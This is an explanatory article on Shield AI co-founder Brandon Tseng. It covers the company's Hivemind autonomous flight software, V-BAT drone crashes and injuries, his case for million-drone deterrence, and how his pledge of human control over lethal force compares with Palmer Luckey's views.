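# Brandon Tseng on AI pilots, autonomous drones and human control of lethal force

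## Who is Brandon Tseng, and what is an AI pilot?

Brandon Tseng is the co-founder and president of Shield AI, an American company that builds military drones and the software that flies them. He was previously a Navy SEAL, a member of the US Navy's special operations force. Shield AI's central product is Hivemind, an "AI pilot" that runs on board an aircraft and senses, plans and steers in place of a human pilot, even without GPS or a radio link. Tseng wants armed forces to field millions of autonomous aircraft, but he also says that a human must always make the decision to kill. Whether he can have both depends partly on how well the software works and partly on what people mean by an autonomous weapon.

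Tseng trained as a mechanical engineer at the US Naval Academy, then spent about a year as a surface warfare officer aboard the USS Pearl Harbor and about six years as a SEAL. In The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, an interview from about 2024, he counts three deployments: one to the Persian Gulf as a ship's officer, and one each to Afghanistan and the Pacific as a SEAL. Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, a 2026 podcast episode, puts the number at four. He came home focused on the problem of soldiers having to enter buildings without knowing who was inside. He then attended Harvard Business School, and in 2015 he founded Shield AI with his older brother Ryan, who had sold a wireless-charging company to the chip maker Qualcomm, and the engineer Andrew Reiter.

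The founders struggled to raise money. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (2026), an interview with the website War on the Rocks, Brandon Tseng recalls that 30 investors turned them down in August 2015. In CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), a public conversation at a Washington think tank, Ryan Tseng says they refused a $5 million offer that required them to give up the military mission, and started a year later with $800,000.

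Investors have since changed their minds. Fortune (2025) reported a valuation of $5.6 billion in December 2025, and Mathews (2026), in *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*, reported $12.7 billion in March 2026. By November it was $28.8 billion, according to Bishop and Cook (2026), in *Shield AI to buy Bill Gates-backed radar maker Echodyne in $5.3B deal*. That is more than fifty times the company's projected revenue for the year, so investors are mostly paying for things Shield AI has yet to do. Gary Steele has been chief executive since March 2025, when he succeeded Ryan Tseng.

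Shield AI's best-known aircraft is the V-BAT, a drone that takes off straight up from its tail and stays in the air for about 12 hours. It costs about $1 million, and armed forces use it mainly for surveillance and finding targets. Shield AI acquired the V-BAT by buying its maker, Martin UAV, in 2021. The company's X-BAT is a much larger combat jet that also flies without a pilot and needs no runway. Its engine is in the same class as the F-16's. Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* reports that the company showed the first prototype in November 2026 and planned to fly it before the end of the year.

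### How Hivemind works

Tseng calls Hivemind self-driving technology for aircraft. The name comes from StarCraft, a video game he likes. In The War Zone interview, he explains the design as perception, cognition and action, which is how the company's chief technology officer, a former robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explains it.

Perception means working out where the aircraft is and what is around it. The software estimates the aircraft's position and motion, builds a map, and recognises objects such as a door, a person or a missile launcher. Finding the aircraft's position is easy with GPS but hard without it, and Ryan Tseng told CSIS that much of the effort in military autonomy goes into regaining the position information that GPS provides. The substitutes he listed include ordinary and thermal cameras, cameras that sight on the stars, radio signals, magnetometers, and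 inertial units, which track how the aircraft accelerates and turns. A camera can match the ground below against a stored map, but this fails at night, on cloudy days and over the sea. He reckons that there are about eight broad conditions to deal with, and that a camera pointed at the ground works in one of them. The software therefore has to combine several imperfect readings into a single best estimate.

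Cognition is the planning, in which the software chooses what to do next to accomplish a mission, such as clearing a building, fighting another aircraft or finding the air defences in an area. Tseng compares these missions to the separate skills a self-driving car needs, such as merging, parking and avoiding cyclists. An aircraft may plan alone or in a team, where each aircraft adjusts to what the others are doing.

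Action is flight control: turning the plan into commands for the aircraft, often by way of an existing autopilot.

All of this runs on computers inside the aircraft, an approach engineers call computing "at the edge". A drone that depends on a distant server stops being useful when an enemy jams the link between them.

The company's first product, a small quadcopter called Nova, is a good example. Soldiers outside a building use it to find out what is inside, and nobody steers it. Nova flies through the doorway, where the walls block GPS and often radio, so it estimates its position from its own sensors and starts to map the first room. It recognises a second door and, because its mission is to search the whole building, picks the unexplored space behind that door as its next destination. The control software flies it there while avoiding the walls. Nova repeats this process in each room,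 and the soldiers get a map and pictures of anyone inside. Ryan Tseng points out that a concrete building or a cave is a small version of a battlefield full of jammers, which is why the founders thought that software for quadcopters could later fly larger aircraft.

### The test record

What became Shield AI's fighter software had its first big test in 2020, at the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the trials as a contest between AI pilots in simulated close-range air combat. The winner was Heron Systems, a small firm that Shield AI bought in 2021. Heron had trained its software by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, and the software also beat human opposition in the simulator. Gregory Allen, who worked at the Defense Department at the time and hosted the CSIS conversation, remembers the result as a wake-up call for generals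 and fighter pilots. The result counts as outside evidence because DARPA set the contest and Shield AI had no part in it, but a simulator tests tactics far more than perception.

Real flights followed in the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. In 2022 Hivemind flew it through basic fighter manoeuvres. Tseng told The War Zone that the pilot on board pushed a button and took his hands off the controls, and the software then flew the aircraft. His brother, Ryan Tseng, says the AI pilot fought a human in a dogfight in the air in 2023. The programme was then one of four finalists for the Collier Trophy, a leading American award for achievement in flight. Because these flights used an Air Force aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit, they are the most solid evidence that Hivemind can fly a fighter, though they are weaker evidence that it can beat one. Ryan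 Tseng presents the 2023 dogfight as a goal the company met but gives no score, and Brandon Tseng said in his interview that he could not yet talk about that year's work.

Tseng did say that the company's fighter-jet AI pilot wins 99.9% of its engagements, which he called superhuman. He didn't say against whom, or whether the engagements took place in real aircraft or in simulation. Even if the software never lost, it would take about 3,000 engagements to be 95% confident that its true rate of losing was no more than one in a thousand (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05). Nobody flies 3,000 dogfights in one modified F-16 in a couple of years. The figure therefore almost certainly comes from simulation, and its value depends on how good the simulated opponents were.

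The claim that Hivemind moves easily between aircraft is better supported. Tseng says it took three years to get an AI pilot to fly the F-16, and 120 days to do the same for the Firejet, a small jet drone made by Kratos. He says two engineers can now get an AI pilot flying a one-way attack drone in less than two weeks, because roughly 90% of the work carries over from one vehicle to the next. The times fell partly because the engineers got faster and partly because the job got easier. Unlike an F-16, a one-way attack drone is cheap, has nobody in it and never has to land.

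Tseng gives a fairer comparison in Masters of Scale, where he says the same attack-drone job would have taken 150 engineers 18 months four years earlier. That is 2,700 engineer-months, compared with about one. The larger figure is his own estimate for a project that nobody ran, but even if it is too high by a factor of ten or fifty, the improvement is still very large.

The Air Force gave Shield AI a contract for software to fly its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the drones it wants to send alongside crewed fighters. One candidate aircraft is the YFQ-44A from Anduril, a rival company co-founded by Palmer Luckey. In a written statement for a profile in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *台裔前「海豹」軍官曾國光創Shield AI 盼自主能力轉化戰略嚇阻* (2026), Tseng says that Hivemind and a second autonomy system each flew a YFQ-44A for part of a single sortie, met the same flight objectives, and returned it safely. If so,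 a buyer could in principle choose the AI pilot and the aircraft separately.

By about 2024, Hivemind had run on six kinds of vehicle. Tseng put the number at more than 30, across air, sea and land, on 24 August 2026, and at more than 40 in the Taiwanese article of 13 September. Perhaps ten were added in those three weeks, which is conceivable since attack drones take two weeks each, or perhaps the two figures count different things.

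Ryan Tseng claims in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, from June 2026, that munitions using Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. This is a company figure, and judging it would require knowing which munitions were used, how many were fired, what counted as a hit, and how often the same weapons hit without the software under the same jamming.

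### Ukraine

Shield AI sent V-BAT aircraft to Ukraine near the start of the full-scale invasion, but they failed because they could not handle the jamming. The company returned in 2024 with a redesigned V-BAT. Ukrainians had told it to expect to lose GPS at about 200 feet, so its engineers had the aircraft use GPS on the ground and switch to another method of navigation at that height.

On the first flight, the V-BAT lost GPS about two feet off the ground. It flew some 60 kilometres in the wrong direction, with Ukrainians and company staff chasing it by car and laptop, until they landed it in a sunflower field. The team changed the software within 24 hours and tried again. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that this time the aircraft found a Russian air-defence system, which he values at about $100 million, worked out its coordinates without GPS, and passed them on for a successful strike. By June 2025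 he counted over 170 flights in Ukraine, all entirely without GPS.

Fortune adds that the V-BAT passed the Ukrainians' own jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024, and the Ukrainians had every reason to be strict. It also reports that, by the company's count, the V-BAT flew more than 35 missions and found more than 200 Russian targets in 2025. That mission count seems a little low next to 170 flights by June, unless a mission can take several flights or most of the flights happened in 2024. Still, the claim that a V-BAT can navigate and find targets where GPS does not work, which many American drones could not do, looks well supported.

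### Crashes, injuries and "high assurance"

Outside reporting is much less favorable about the V-BAT's reliability than about its ability to fly through jamming. *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military*, a June 2026 Reuters investigation by Jeans, drew on interviews with 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and on legal and company documents. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Jeans that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's internal fleet over 18 months. One crash burned more than 40 acres of grass in Texas. In February 2026 the company stopped flying for several weeks to find out why the drones were crashing.

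Shield AI replied that mishaps are common for a drone of this kind, that customers had had only 10 since early 2025, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Even if all those hours had been flown in those 18 months, which is a far too generous assumption, the company would have lost an aircraft for every 360 hours of flight. The customer figure is more encouraging, but it means little without the number of hours those customers flew.

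Jeans does not sort the crashes by cause, so it is unclear how many were Hivemind's fault. An engine failure, for example, would not be evidence against an AI pilot. One incident did involve a failure of perception. Two people told Jeans that during a test of a new system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, a V-BAT failed to detect a Cessna carrying two employees and one employee's young son, and the Cessna had to steer out of the way. Separately, Jacob Miller, a former product manager, says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. His whistleblower complaint alleges that Shield AI told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it, and that the company falsified or removed data in mishap reports. Shield AI says his claims lack merit. The allegations, if true, would cast doubt on the company's other demonstrations too.

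The V-BAT has also injured people. At a US Navy demonstration in April 2024, a service member approached the drone as it landed, and its spinning blades partially severed his fingers. CFO Dive reports that the accident pushed back the company's timelines for winning customers and making a profit. Shield AI changed the landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers* quotes Brandon Tseng's reply to Forbes that the aircraft kept "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures".

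On 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third on a boat off the Texas coast. The company again blamed a breach of safety procedures. Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Tseng's record is odd because it excludes any injury that follows a mistake by the victim, and a good safety design is supposed to allow for mistakes.

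In Masters of Scale, Tseng says that military AI is really about reliability and "high assurance", meaning strong evidence that a system does what its makers intend and nothing else. People who worry about it, he says, think of the Terminator films. He gives the example of the F-16, where Shield AI had to prove that its software was safe and certify it before the Air Force would let the company try it.

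That is a fair point, but the Air Force cleared only an experiment in a test aircraft with a pilot on board. Clearing the same software to fly over a city with nobody on board, or to release a weapon, would take different evidence. Ryan Tseng describes assurance to CSIS as airworthiness plus protection against hacking, and neither covers whether the software can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck.

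Certification is also in tension with what happened in Ukraine. A certificate covers only the version of the software that was tested, and the V-BAT succeeded there because engineers rewrote its software overnight. Ryan Tseng says a change to flight software can take most of a year in some American programmes. He would like to develop, test and deploy changes in 24 hours without giving up assurance, but says a lot of work remains before anyone can. Until then, a force that updates its AI pilots at wartime speed will fly software with much less testing behind it than the F-16 had.

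### Flying is not attacking

When Tseng says that Nova clears a building "fully autonomously", he means that nobody pilots it. In arguments about weapons, a fully autonomous weapon is one that, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone steers the weapon. A land mine fits it despite being unable to move, because nobody chooses the mine's victims. A V-BAT can cross a jammed front line without a pilot, but it kills nobody unless people use its coordinates to order a strike.

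People can keep control over an attack in several ways, and the differences are large.

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each attack before it happens. A V-BAT finds a missile launcher and sends back a picture, and an officer looks at it and orders the strike. Without the order there is no strike.
- **Human on the loop:** the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor switches it off.
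- **Advance authorisation:** a person sets the targets, area and time beforehand, and the system attacks within those limits. A commander sends out an attack drone to hit any air-defence radar it finds in one valley between midnight and two in the morning.

The warship's gun is a fully autonomous weapon by the definition above, because it needs no further human action to fire, even though a sailor is watching. The drone in the valley is one too. The commander chose the kind of target, the place and the hours, but the drone selects the particular radar. If the commander had named one radar at known coordinates, a person would have selected the target, and the drone would be closer to an ordinary cruise missile. So one person can correctly say that a human made the decision to strike, and another that a fully autonomous weapon carried it out.

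Whether a drone flies itself and whether a person must approve each attack are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. The War Zone asked Tseng whether humans are in the loop when weapons are involved. He said they absolutely are, and that there is a ground control station. He then described an engineer who was answering questions from about 20 customers while the team of V-BATs he was responsible for flew itself. The engineer's story is about autonomous flight, and a ground station only means that a person is able to watch, so neither shows whether that person must approve each attack.

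## Why does Tseng want armed forces to field millions of autonomous aircraft?

Tseng wants millions of drones mainly to deter invasion. He thinks that invading a country with that many would bring such heavy losses that nobody would try. He also argues that jamming has made remotely piloted aircraft unreliable, that large drones are too expensive to lose, that no country can train enough pilots, and that China is moving faster than the United States. The evidence is strongest for the argument about jamming and weakest for the one about deterrence, although deterrence best explains why he wants millions of aircraft.

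### Deterrence

Tseng credits nuclear weapons with preventing nuclear war and asks what could do the same for conventional war. The United States has relied on stationing an aircraft carrier and its escorts off the coast of a country it wants to warn. But rivals now have anti-ship missiles that outrange the carrier group. Tseng told Masters of Scale that millions of drones will therefore take over its role. In *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security* (2023), a written statement to senators, he says AI pilots could deter on a scale not seen since nuclear weapons appeared.

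His example is Ukraine. If it had put even hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week before the 2022 invasion, he says, "I promise you that Putin would not have invaded."

Nobody can check this, because it didn't happen and the answer depends on what Putin believed in February 2022, when no army had yet used drones on that scale. A leader who expects to win in a few days may not take much notice of a weapon he has never seen work.

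The war does support a narrower claim, that drones are good at stopping an army once it attacks. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast hosted by Jon Bateman, the researcher Steve Feldstein says Ukraine was making about 4.5 million drones a year. He thinks they have made it almost impossible to mass forces along the front and break through. Yet Russia kept attacking. That makes Tseng's promise look overconfident, but it doesn't refute him, because governments often continue wars they would not have started had they known the losses.

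The comparison with nuclear weapons is also shaky. One warhead can destroy a city, and there is no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Drones have to get past jamming, guns, nets and other drones, and defenders keep improving all of these. The strength of a drone force also depends on software that the other side can't inspect, so two rivals could each believe they would win.

The idea matters most for Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, proposed a "hellscape" of drones in the air and at sea to stop a Chinese invasion. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that supporters think this could deter China by making an invasion too damaging. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, agree that drones help Taiwan, but only if it can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and cope with Chinese countermeasures.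 The Diplomat (2025) points out that building up Taiwan's drone defences gives China a reason to attack before they are ready.

### Jamming

Tseng first thought about jamming when a Naval Academy classmate, an F-18 pilot, told him that large American drones over Syria were losing GPS and their radio links, just as quadcopters do indoors. In *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025), an interview by Shield AI's business partner Booz Allen, Tseng says electronic warfare in Ukraine has brought down thousands of drones a month and made HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, much less effective.

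Outside evidence supports this argument. *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine* (MacColl, 2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that drones from American start-ups had almost universally failed to operate through Russian electronic warfare. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), a US official says that some of the Reapers lost in the war with Iran crashed after the link to their operators failed. Jamming may not have caused those failures, but an aircraft that could fly itself home might have survived either way.

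Tseng expects worse jamming over Taiwan. He told War on the Rocks that Taiwan is buying too many things that will become "expensive, useless hardware" once China cuts off GPS and communications. He means GPS-guided weapons and anything that needs a live video or control link. He wants Taiwan and the United States to test every weapon under jamming, or buy only systems that have already worked in Ukraine. This is good advice, even though following it would help his company.

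But some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a cable as they fly, which keeps a human pilot in control without a radio signal. Feldstein says that only about 10,000 of some 2.4 million drones in use a year earlier, or about 0.4%, had any AI.

The main obstacle he describes is price. With one popular addition, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone for the last kilometre if the link drops. The $100 versions work badly, and a good one costs about as much as the $400 attack drone that carries it. If the software doubles the price of a drone, it has to roughly double the chance of a hit to be worth buying. If Ryan Tseng is right that munitions with Hivemind hit at least 75% of the time, Hivemind would be worth that doubled price wherever fewer than about 37% hit without it. Heavy jamming could easily push the rate that low, so the case for autonomy is strongest on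 the parts of a front where jamming is heaviest.

### Cost

As a SEAL in Afghanistan, Tseng used Predators and Reapers, the large armed drones of the American wars after 2001. He says they cost about $40 million each, while a V-BAT does the same job for about $1 million. His $40 million figure is fair, since the Air Force prices a Reaper at $30 million to $50 million, depending on its sensors and weapons.

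His count of American losses varies. He told Masters of Scale that the Houthis in Yemen had shot down 26 of these drones since October 2023 and Iran had shot down 14, a total of 40. In August 2026 he told War on the Rocks that the United States had lost roughly 50 since 2023.

Independent figures put the total higher. Good Morning America quoted a US official as saying the Houthis had brought down at least 15 Reapers by April 2025. Baldor (2025), writing for the Associated Press, reported that seven went down in less than six weeks. ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026) put the count for Iran alone at 30 by early July. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by mid-August the US had lost at least 45 in the war with Iran, out of a fleet of about 185. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still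 listed 45 Reapers in October, plus three MQ-1 drones.

Tseng's figure for the Houthis looks higher than the official one, but he isn't exaggerating the overall problem, because the total was already at least 60 when he said 50.

Tseng exaggerates how well a V-BAT can replace a Reaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Houthis Shoot Down Third MQ-9* says the Reaper can fly for up to 24 hours and as high as 50,000 feet, while Tseng says the V-BAT can fly for 13 hours. The Reaper can also attack, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* describes Reapers finding and destroying missile launchers. By Tseng's figures, a V-BAT weighs about 120 pounds and the larger drone about 10,000. One Hellfire missile, the Reaper's usual weapon, weighs about 100 pounds, so a V-BAT can send back video and coordinates but something else has to carry the weapon.

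The purchase prices suggest a forty-fold saving, but Tseng claims only "10 times better overall cost" in War on the Rocks, which is more believable and still very good. Even the 50 or more V-BATs that crashed in Shield AI's own testing and training would have cost about as much as one or two Reapers. The Pentagon seems to accept the general point, since it plans to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed drones that can swarm their targets.

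The V-BAT is still far too expensive for a million-drone force, since a million of them would cost $1 trillion, more than the $800 billion that Tseng gives as the size of a large military budget. Most of the aircraft would have to be much simpler, and good autonomy is hardest to afford on simple aircraft. The Diplomat makes a similar point about Taiwan, saying that a drone that can guide itself and resist Chinese jamming costs far more than the "cheap and plentiful" drones that a country can replace in large numbers.

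### Pilots

Tseng told Booz Allen that the United States will have to field millions of autonomous systems and can't train enough people to fly them. It already has too few pilots for its fleet. In *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee* (2024), he says one person will soon command thousands of drones. He told MacColl that one person could command a million, and compared this to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a child directs armies in space.

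Tseng's argument is much stronger for a force that wants to launch 100,000 aircraft in the same hour, as a defence of the Taiwan Strait might require, than for one that spreads its flights over a year, as Ukraine does. Ukraine uses millions of drones a year and, according to Feldstein, usually has one pilot for each drone in flight. At 4.5 million a year, it would use about 12,000 a day, and if each pilot flew five a day, it would need about 2,500 pilots on duty. Even with several shifts and large crews, an army can train enough people for that.

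Taking pilots out of the aircraft also saves their lives. Early in the war with Iran, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Reapers had helped keep crewed American fighters from being shot down over hostile territory. If the 45 lost Reapers had been crewed aircraft, dozens of Americans might have died or been captured.

For the same reason, critics worry that such aircraft make it easier to go to war. Feldstein says that militaries are more inclined to use force when they risk machines instead of soldiers. He cites Gaza, where a strong army fought a weak opponent and drones produced no defensive stalemate. Tseng responds to fears about millions of drones by saying that they deter aggression, but that only protects countries that have enough drones of their own and does little for people who face a much stronger army.

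### China

Tseng has worried about China for years. In *Tesla shows us the risks when dominant incumbents fail to be bold* (2021), he compared China's military to Tesla and America's to General Motors, which made good products but changed too slowly. He now says that the United States still leads in AI and autonomy but that China is improving faster and could overtake it. Part of his evidence is classified, and he describes China's defence industry as deliberately opaque, so outsiders can't really judge this claim.

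Tseng told War on the Rocks that China has two to three times America's industrial capacity. For every industrial robot that American factories added in 2024, he said, Chinese factories added almost ten, and subsidies to industry take up about ten times as large a share of China's economy as of America's. He concludes that the United States can't match Chinese production alone, but that it probably has more capacity than China when combined with allies and partners such as Taiwan, Japan, Australia, South Korea, the Philippines and India.

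This fits poorly with his call for millions of drones. If the side with more cheap aircraft wins, the side with more factories has the advantage, and Tseng himself says that is China. Small Wars Journal's *The Perfect Swarm* (2026) warns that China could use millions of low-cost drones to overwhelm Taiwan's planned air defences and clear a path for its rockets. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, thinks China's large drone fleet could give it an edge in a war over Taiwan, and adds that drones alone would not win such a war for the United States. Adding up allied factories also assumes that every ally would use them for the same war. Better software could make up for smaller numbers, but only while America keeps its lead, which Tseng fears it will lose.

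An arms race is the obvious risk. Tseng says that if China announced an army of 100 million drones, it would terrify the United States. An American announcement would presumably have the same effect in Beijing. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects production of cheap drones to accelerate, partly because of the "Red Queen effect", in which each side has to keep improving just to hold its position. Tseng replies that China is already racing and that America must not lose. He may be right, and that would be a reason to keep up with China, but it doesn't show that two enormous drone forces would be stable.

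Autonomous aircraft might, for instance, start a fight by accident. Suppose American and Chinese AI pilots are patrolling close together over the Taiwan Strait. One aircraft swerves to avoid a collision, the other side's software treats the move as an attack, and dozens of aircraft react before an officer has looked at a screen. Tseng's rule that only a human may decide to kill would prevent the first shot, provided both sides followed it.

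On the other hand, governments have less reason to retaliate when nobody dies. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash, and the two countries did not fight. But that incident involved only one drone, and two large autonomous forces have not yet confronted each other.

### What he asked of Congress

In his 2023 statement, Tseng told senators that the Defense Department claimed to be spending $4 billion on AI, but he could find almost no established programmes built on AI and aimed at deterring adversaries. He said that in most programmes the department pays for hardware and treats software as an afterthought. He wanted it to budget for autonomy software from the start, as it does for an engine.

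He also asked for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI, like the exemptions in that year's executive order on AI. He argued that the Defense Department already has more guidance on AI than any other agency, and that rules for consumer products shouldn't automatically apply to military ones. He said the technology would still need verification and public trust. Different rules for a chatbot and a fighter jet are reasonable, but a broad waiver would leave the Pentagon to regulate what it buys, under policies it can change without a vote in Congress.

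In September 2024, Tseng asked the House Armed Services Committee to change how the Pentagon buys equipment. Officials now write a detailed specification and companies bid to meet it. He says approving and funding a specification can take 3 to 20 years. He wanted the military to describe a problem and let companies propose solutions. In the hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026), he objects to being told to build something that flies at 1,000 miles per hour for eight hours. He would rather hear what effect the military needs in an area and what it faces there. One company might then offer an F-35, and Shield AI a swarm of V-BATs.

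Tseng's written statement set a target of 25% of all spending on research, operations, maintenance and acquisition within three years. That is a huge share for an untested system, especially as he wanted its evaluation criteria to contain no specific requirements. Specifications can be slow and foolish, but they let a buyer insist on features a company might neglect, such as a propeller that doesn't injure the people recovering the drone.

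Tseng also proposed that major units practise at least two full missions under jamming before they deploy, with reports within 30 days on how their equipment performed. This smaller proposal was better because any company's equipment could pass or fail the test.

### The forecast and the money

In 2015 Tseng expected autonomous systems to be everywhere in defence by 2035, but he now says 2040–2045. He told War on the Rocks that he had underestimated how long procurement and investors would take to catch up. That is surely part of the explanation, but the V-BAT's early failures in Ukraine suggest the technology also developed more slowly than he expected. His other forecast, that every modern military will "proclaim" a million-drone force within five years, is much easier to meet, because a government can announce a force long before it has one.

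Nearly everything he recommends would also make Shield AI richer. He wants to deliver a million AI pilots to customers within ten years and 100 million within twenty. About two-thirds of the company's revenue in 2025 came from abroad. The German Marshall Fund's *Developing Taiwan’s Drone Ecosystem* notes that Taiwan has committed roughly $3 billion to its drone industry and that Shield AI has signed an agreement with AIDC, a Taiwanese aircraft maker. This financial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong, and the ones about jamming and Reaper losses don't depend on his word, but it is a good reason to be careful with claims that only he or his company can support.

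Masters of Scale asked Tseng whether war is good for business. He said the question doesn't trouble him, that people in defence companies aren't motivated by a desire for unrest, and that he has seen war and doesn't want it. Shield AI has a saying that "the greatest victory requires no war."

There is no reason to doubt that Tseng means what he says, but his company also has a financial interest. Taiwan is buying drones because it fears an invasion, and Shield AI can profit from that fear even if the invasion never comes.

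## What has Tseng said about machines deciding to kill, and how does Palmer Luckey differ?

Tseng says that a person must always make the decision to kill. Palmer Luckey of Anduril says that refusing to let a machine make that decision can lead to deaths. They disagree about the principle but may well accept many of the same weapons. Tseng has cited with approval a missile that found its own target, and Anduril says that someone must be accountable for every death.

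### The Tomahawk

In his written statement to senators on 6 December 2023, Tseng called the weaponisation of autonomous systems "inevitable" and said it had already happened. He gave the example of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for and attack Soviet ships. He called it "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon". People doubted at first that it would reach its target, he wrote, but "now, it's a generally trusted technology."

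The missile entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog history that draws on the naval analyst Norman Friedman, explains how it could attack ships about 250 nautical miles away, far beyond what the crew firing it could see. The Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders to estimate where a Soviet ship would be, usually from data less than an hour old. The missile flew there and followed a search pattern, looking for a ship whose radar signals matched those of the intended target.

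Nobody approved the final choice of ship, so this was a fully autonomous weapon. It was also a clear case of advance authorisation, because an officer had chosen the kind of ship, the area and the time. Tseng qualified his claim that it was the first such weapon with "arguably", and it probably wasn't the first, since CNAS (2021) traces American weapons with autonomous functions back eight decades.

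His claim that people came to trust it is weaker. In one simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and 61 hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended ship, but 12% did. About one in ten of the missiles that hit anything hit a neutral ship.

After the Cold War the Navy converted these missiles to attack targets on land. The Tomahawk that became famous is this land-attack version, which flies to a location chosen beforehand. The Navy therefore gave up the version that searched for its target. The disappearance of the Soviet fleet may explain that better than the missile's poor accuracy does, and modern sensors are far better. Even so, this is a strange example of people learning to trust autonomous weapons.

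### "No one wants that"

MacColl interviewed Tseng for the technology site TechCrunch in late September 2024. Tseng said he had himself made the moral decision to use lethal force. "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," he said, adding that Shield AI and the US military both took this view. When MacColl asked what would happen if the United States changed its position, Tseng called that "a crazy hypothetical" and said, "Congress doesn't want that. No one wants that."

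In his 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, Tseng said the decision to kill was "100% a human decision", and that this was the policy of his company, the Pentagon and NATO. This time he added that the machine helps carry out the "commander's intent", the military term for what a commander wants an operation to achieve. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, disputes the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop.

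He compared such weapons to his self-driving Tesla, which will never decide to start flying because nobody built it to fly. Weapons, he said, won't make these decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so." The comparison offers reassurance that a machine won't exceed its design, but much less that it won't make mistakes while doing what its makers designed it to do, as when a Tesla misjudges a junction.

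Taken literally, Tseng's statements from 2023 and 2024 conflict. The US Navy wanted a fully autonomous weapon, bought it and put it on ships. Tseng cited it to senators as a precedent in 2023, and less than ten months later he told MacColl that no one wanted such weapons. He may have changed his mind, but a simpler explanation is that he was using the words differently.

MacColl had asked about weapons where the AI decides when to kill. An officer who fires a Tomahawk at Soviet ships has already decided to kill the crew of one of them, even if he doesn't know which. On this reading, a human made the decision and the missile carried out his intent, so Tseng's statements are all consistent, and his remark about what humans have "allowed" fits well.

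But it also makes his promise much weaker. Almost every weapon would pass, even a land mine, because a person launched or buried it. Tseng would only be ruling out machines that start killing without anyone's permission, which hardly anyone wants. Most people who hear "always a human decision" probably imagine an officer looking at a picture and approving the strike. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tseng's statements show the trouble this causes.

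### Luckey and the land mine

Five days after Tseng's interview, Luckey gave a talk at Pepperdine University in California. He founded the virtual reality company Oculus, sold it to Facebook for $2 billion at 21, and co-founded Anduril in 2017. In October 2026, *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026) reported that he was leading a 120-day Pentagon study of future weapons with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich.

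Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* reports that in the talk, Luckey challenged critics who say a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. He asked what was so moral about a land mine that will blow up a bus full of schoolchildren as readily as a Russian tank. He also argued that an army without precise weapons that work despite jamming will have to use larger bombs, which kill more bystanders.

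Luckey told the audience that America's adversaries were running a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries out of using military AI. Russia and China may well welcome Western restraint, but some of the most prominent people asking for limits are not adversaries. Austria's foreign minister called this "the Oppenheimer Moment of our generation" (Tirone, 2024). Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* describes a joint appeal for new restrictions by the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee. Luckey also said at Pepperdine that he was "a propagandist" who would twist the truth to persuade people, which is a good reason to check his facts, though the land mine argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

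Anduril then tried to soften Luckey's remarks. Shannon Prior, a spokesperson, said he didn't mean that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own, and that he was worried about "bad people using bad AI", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*.

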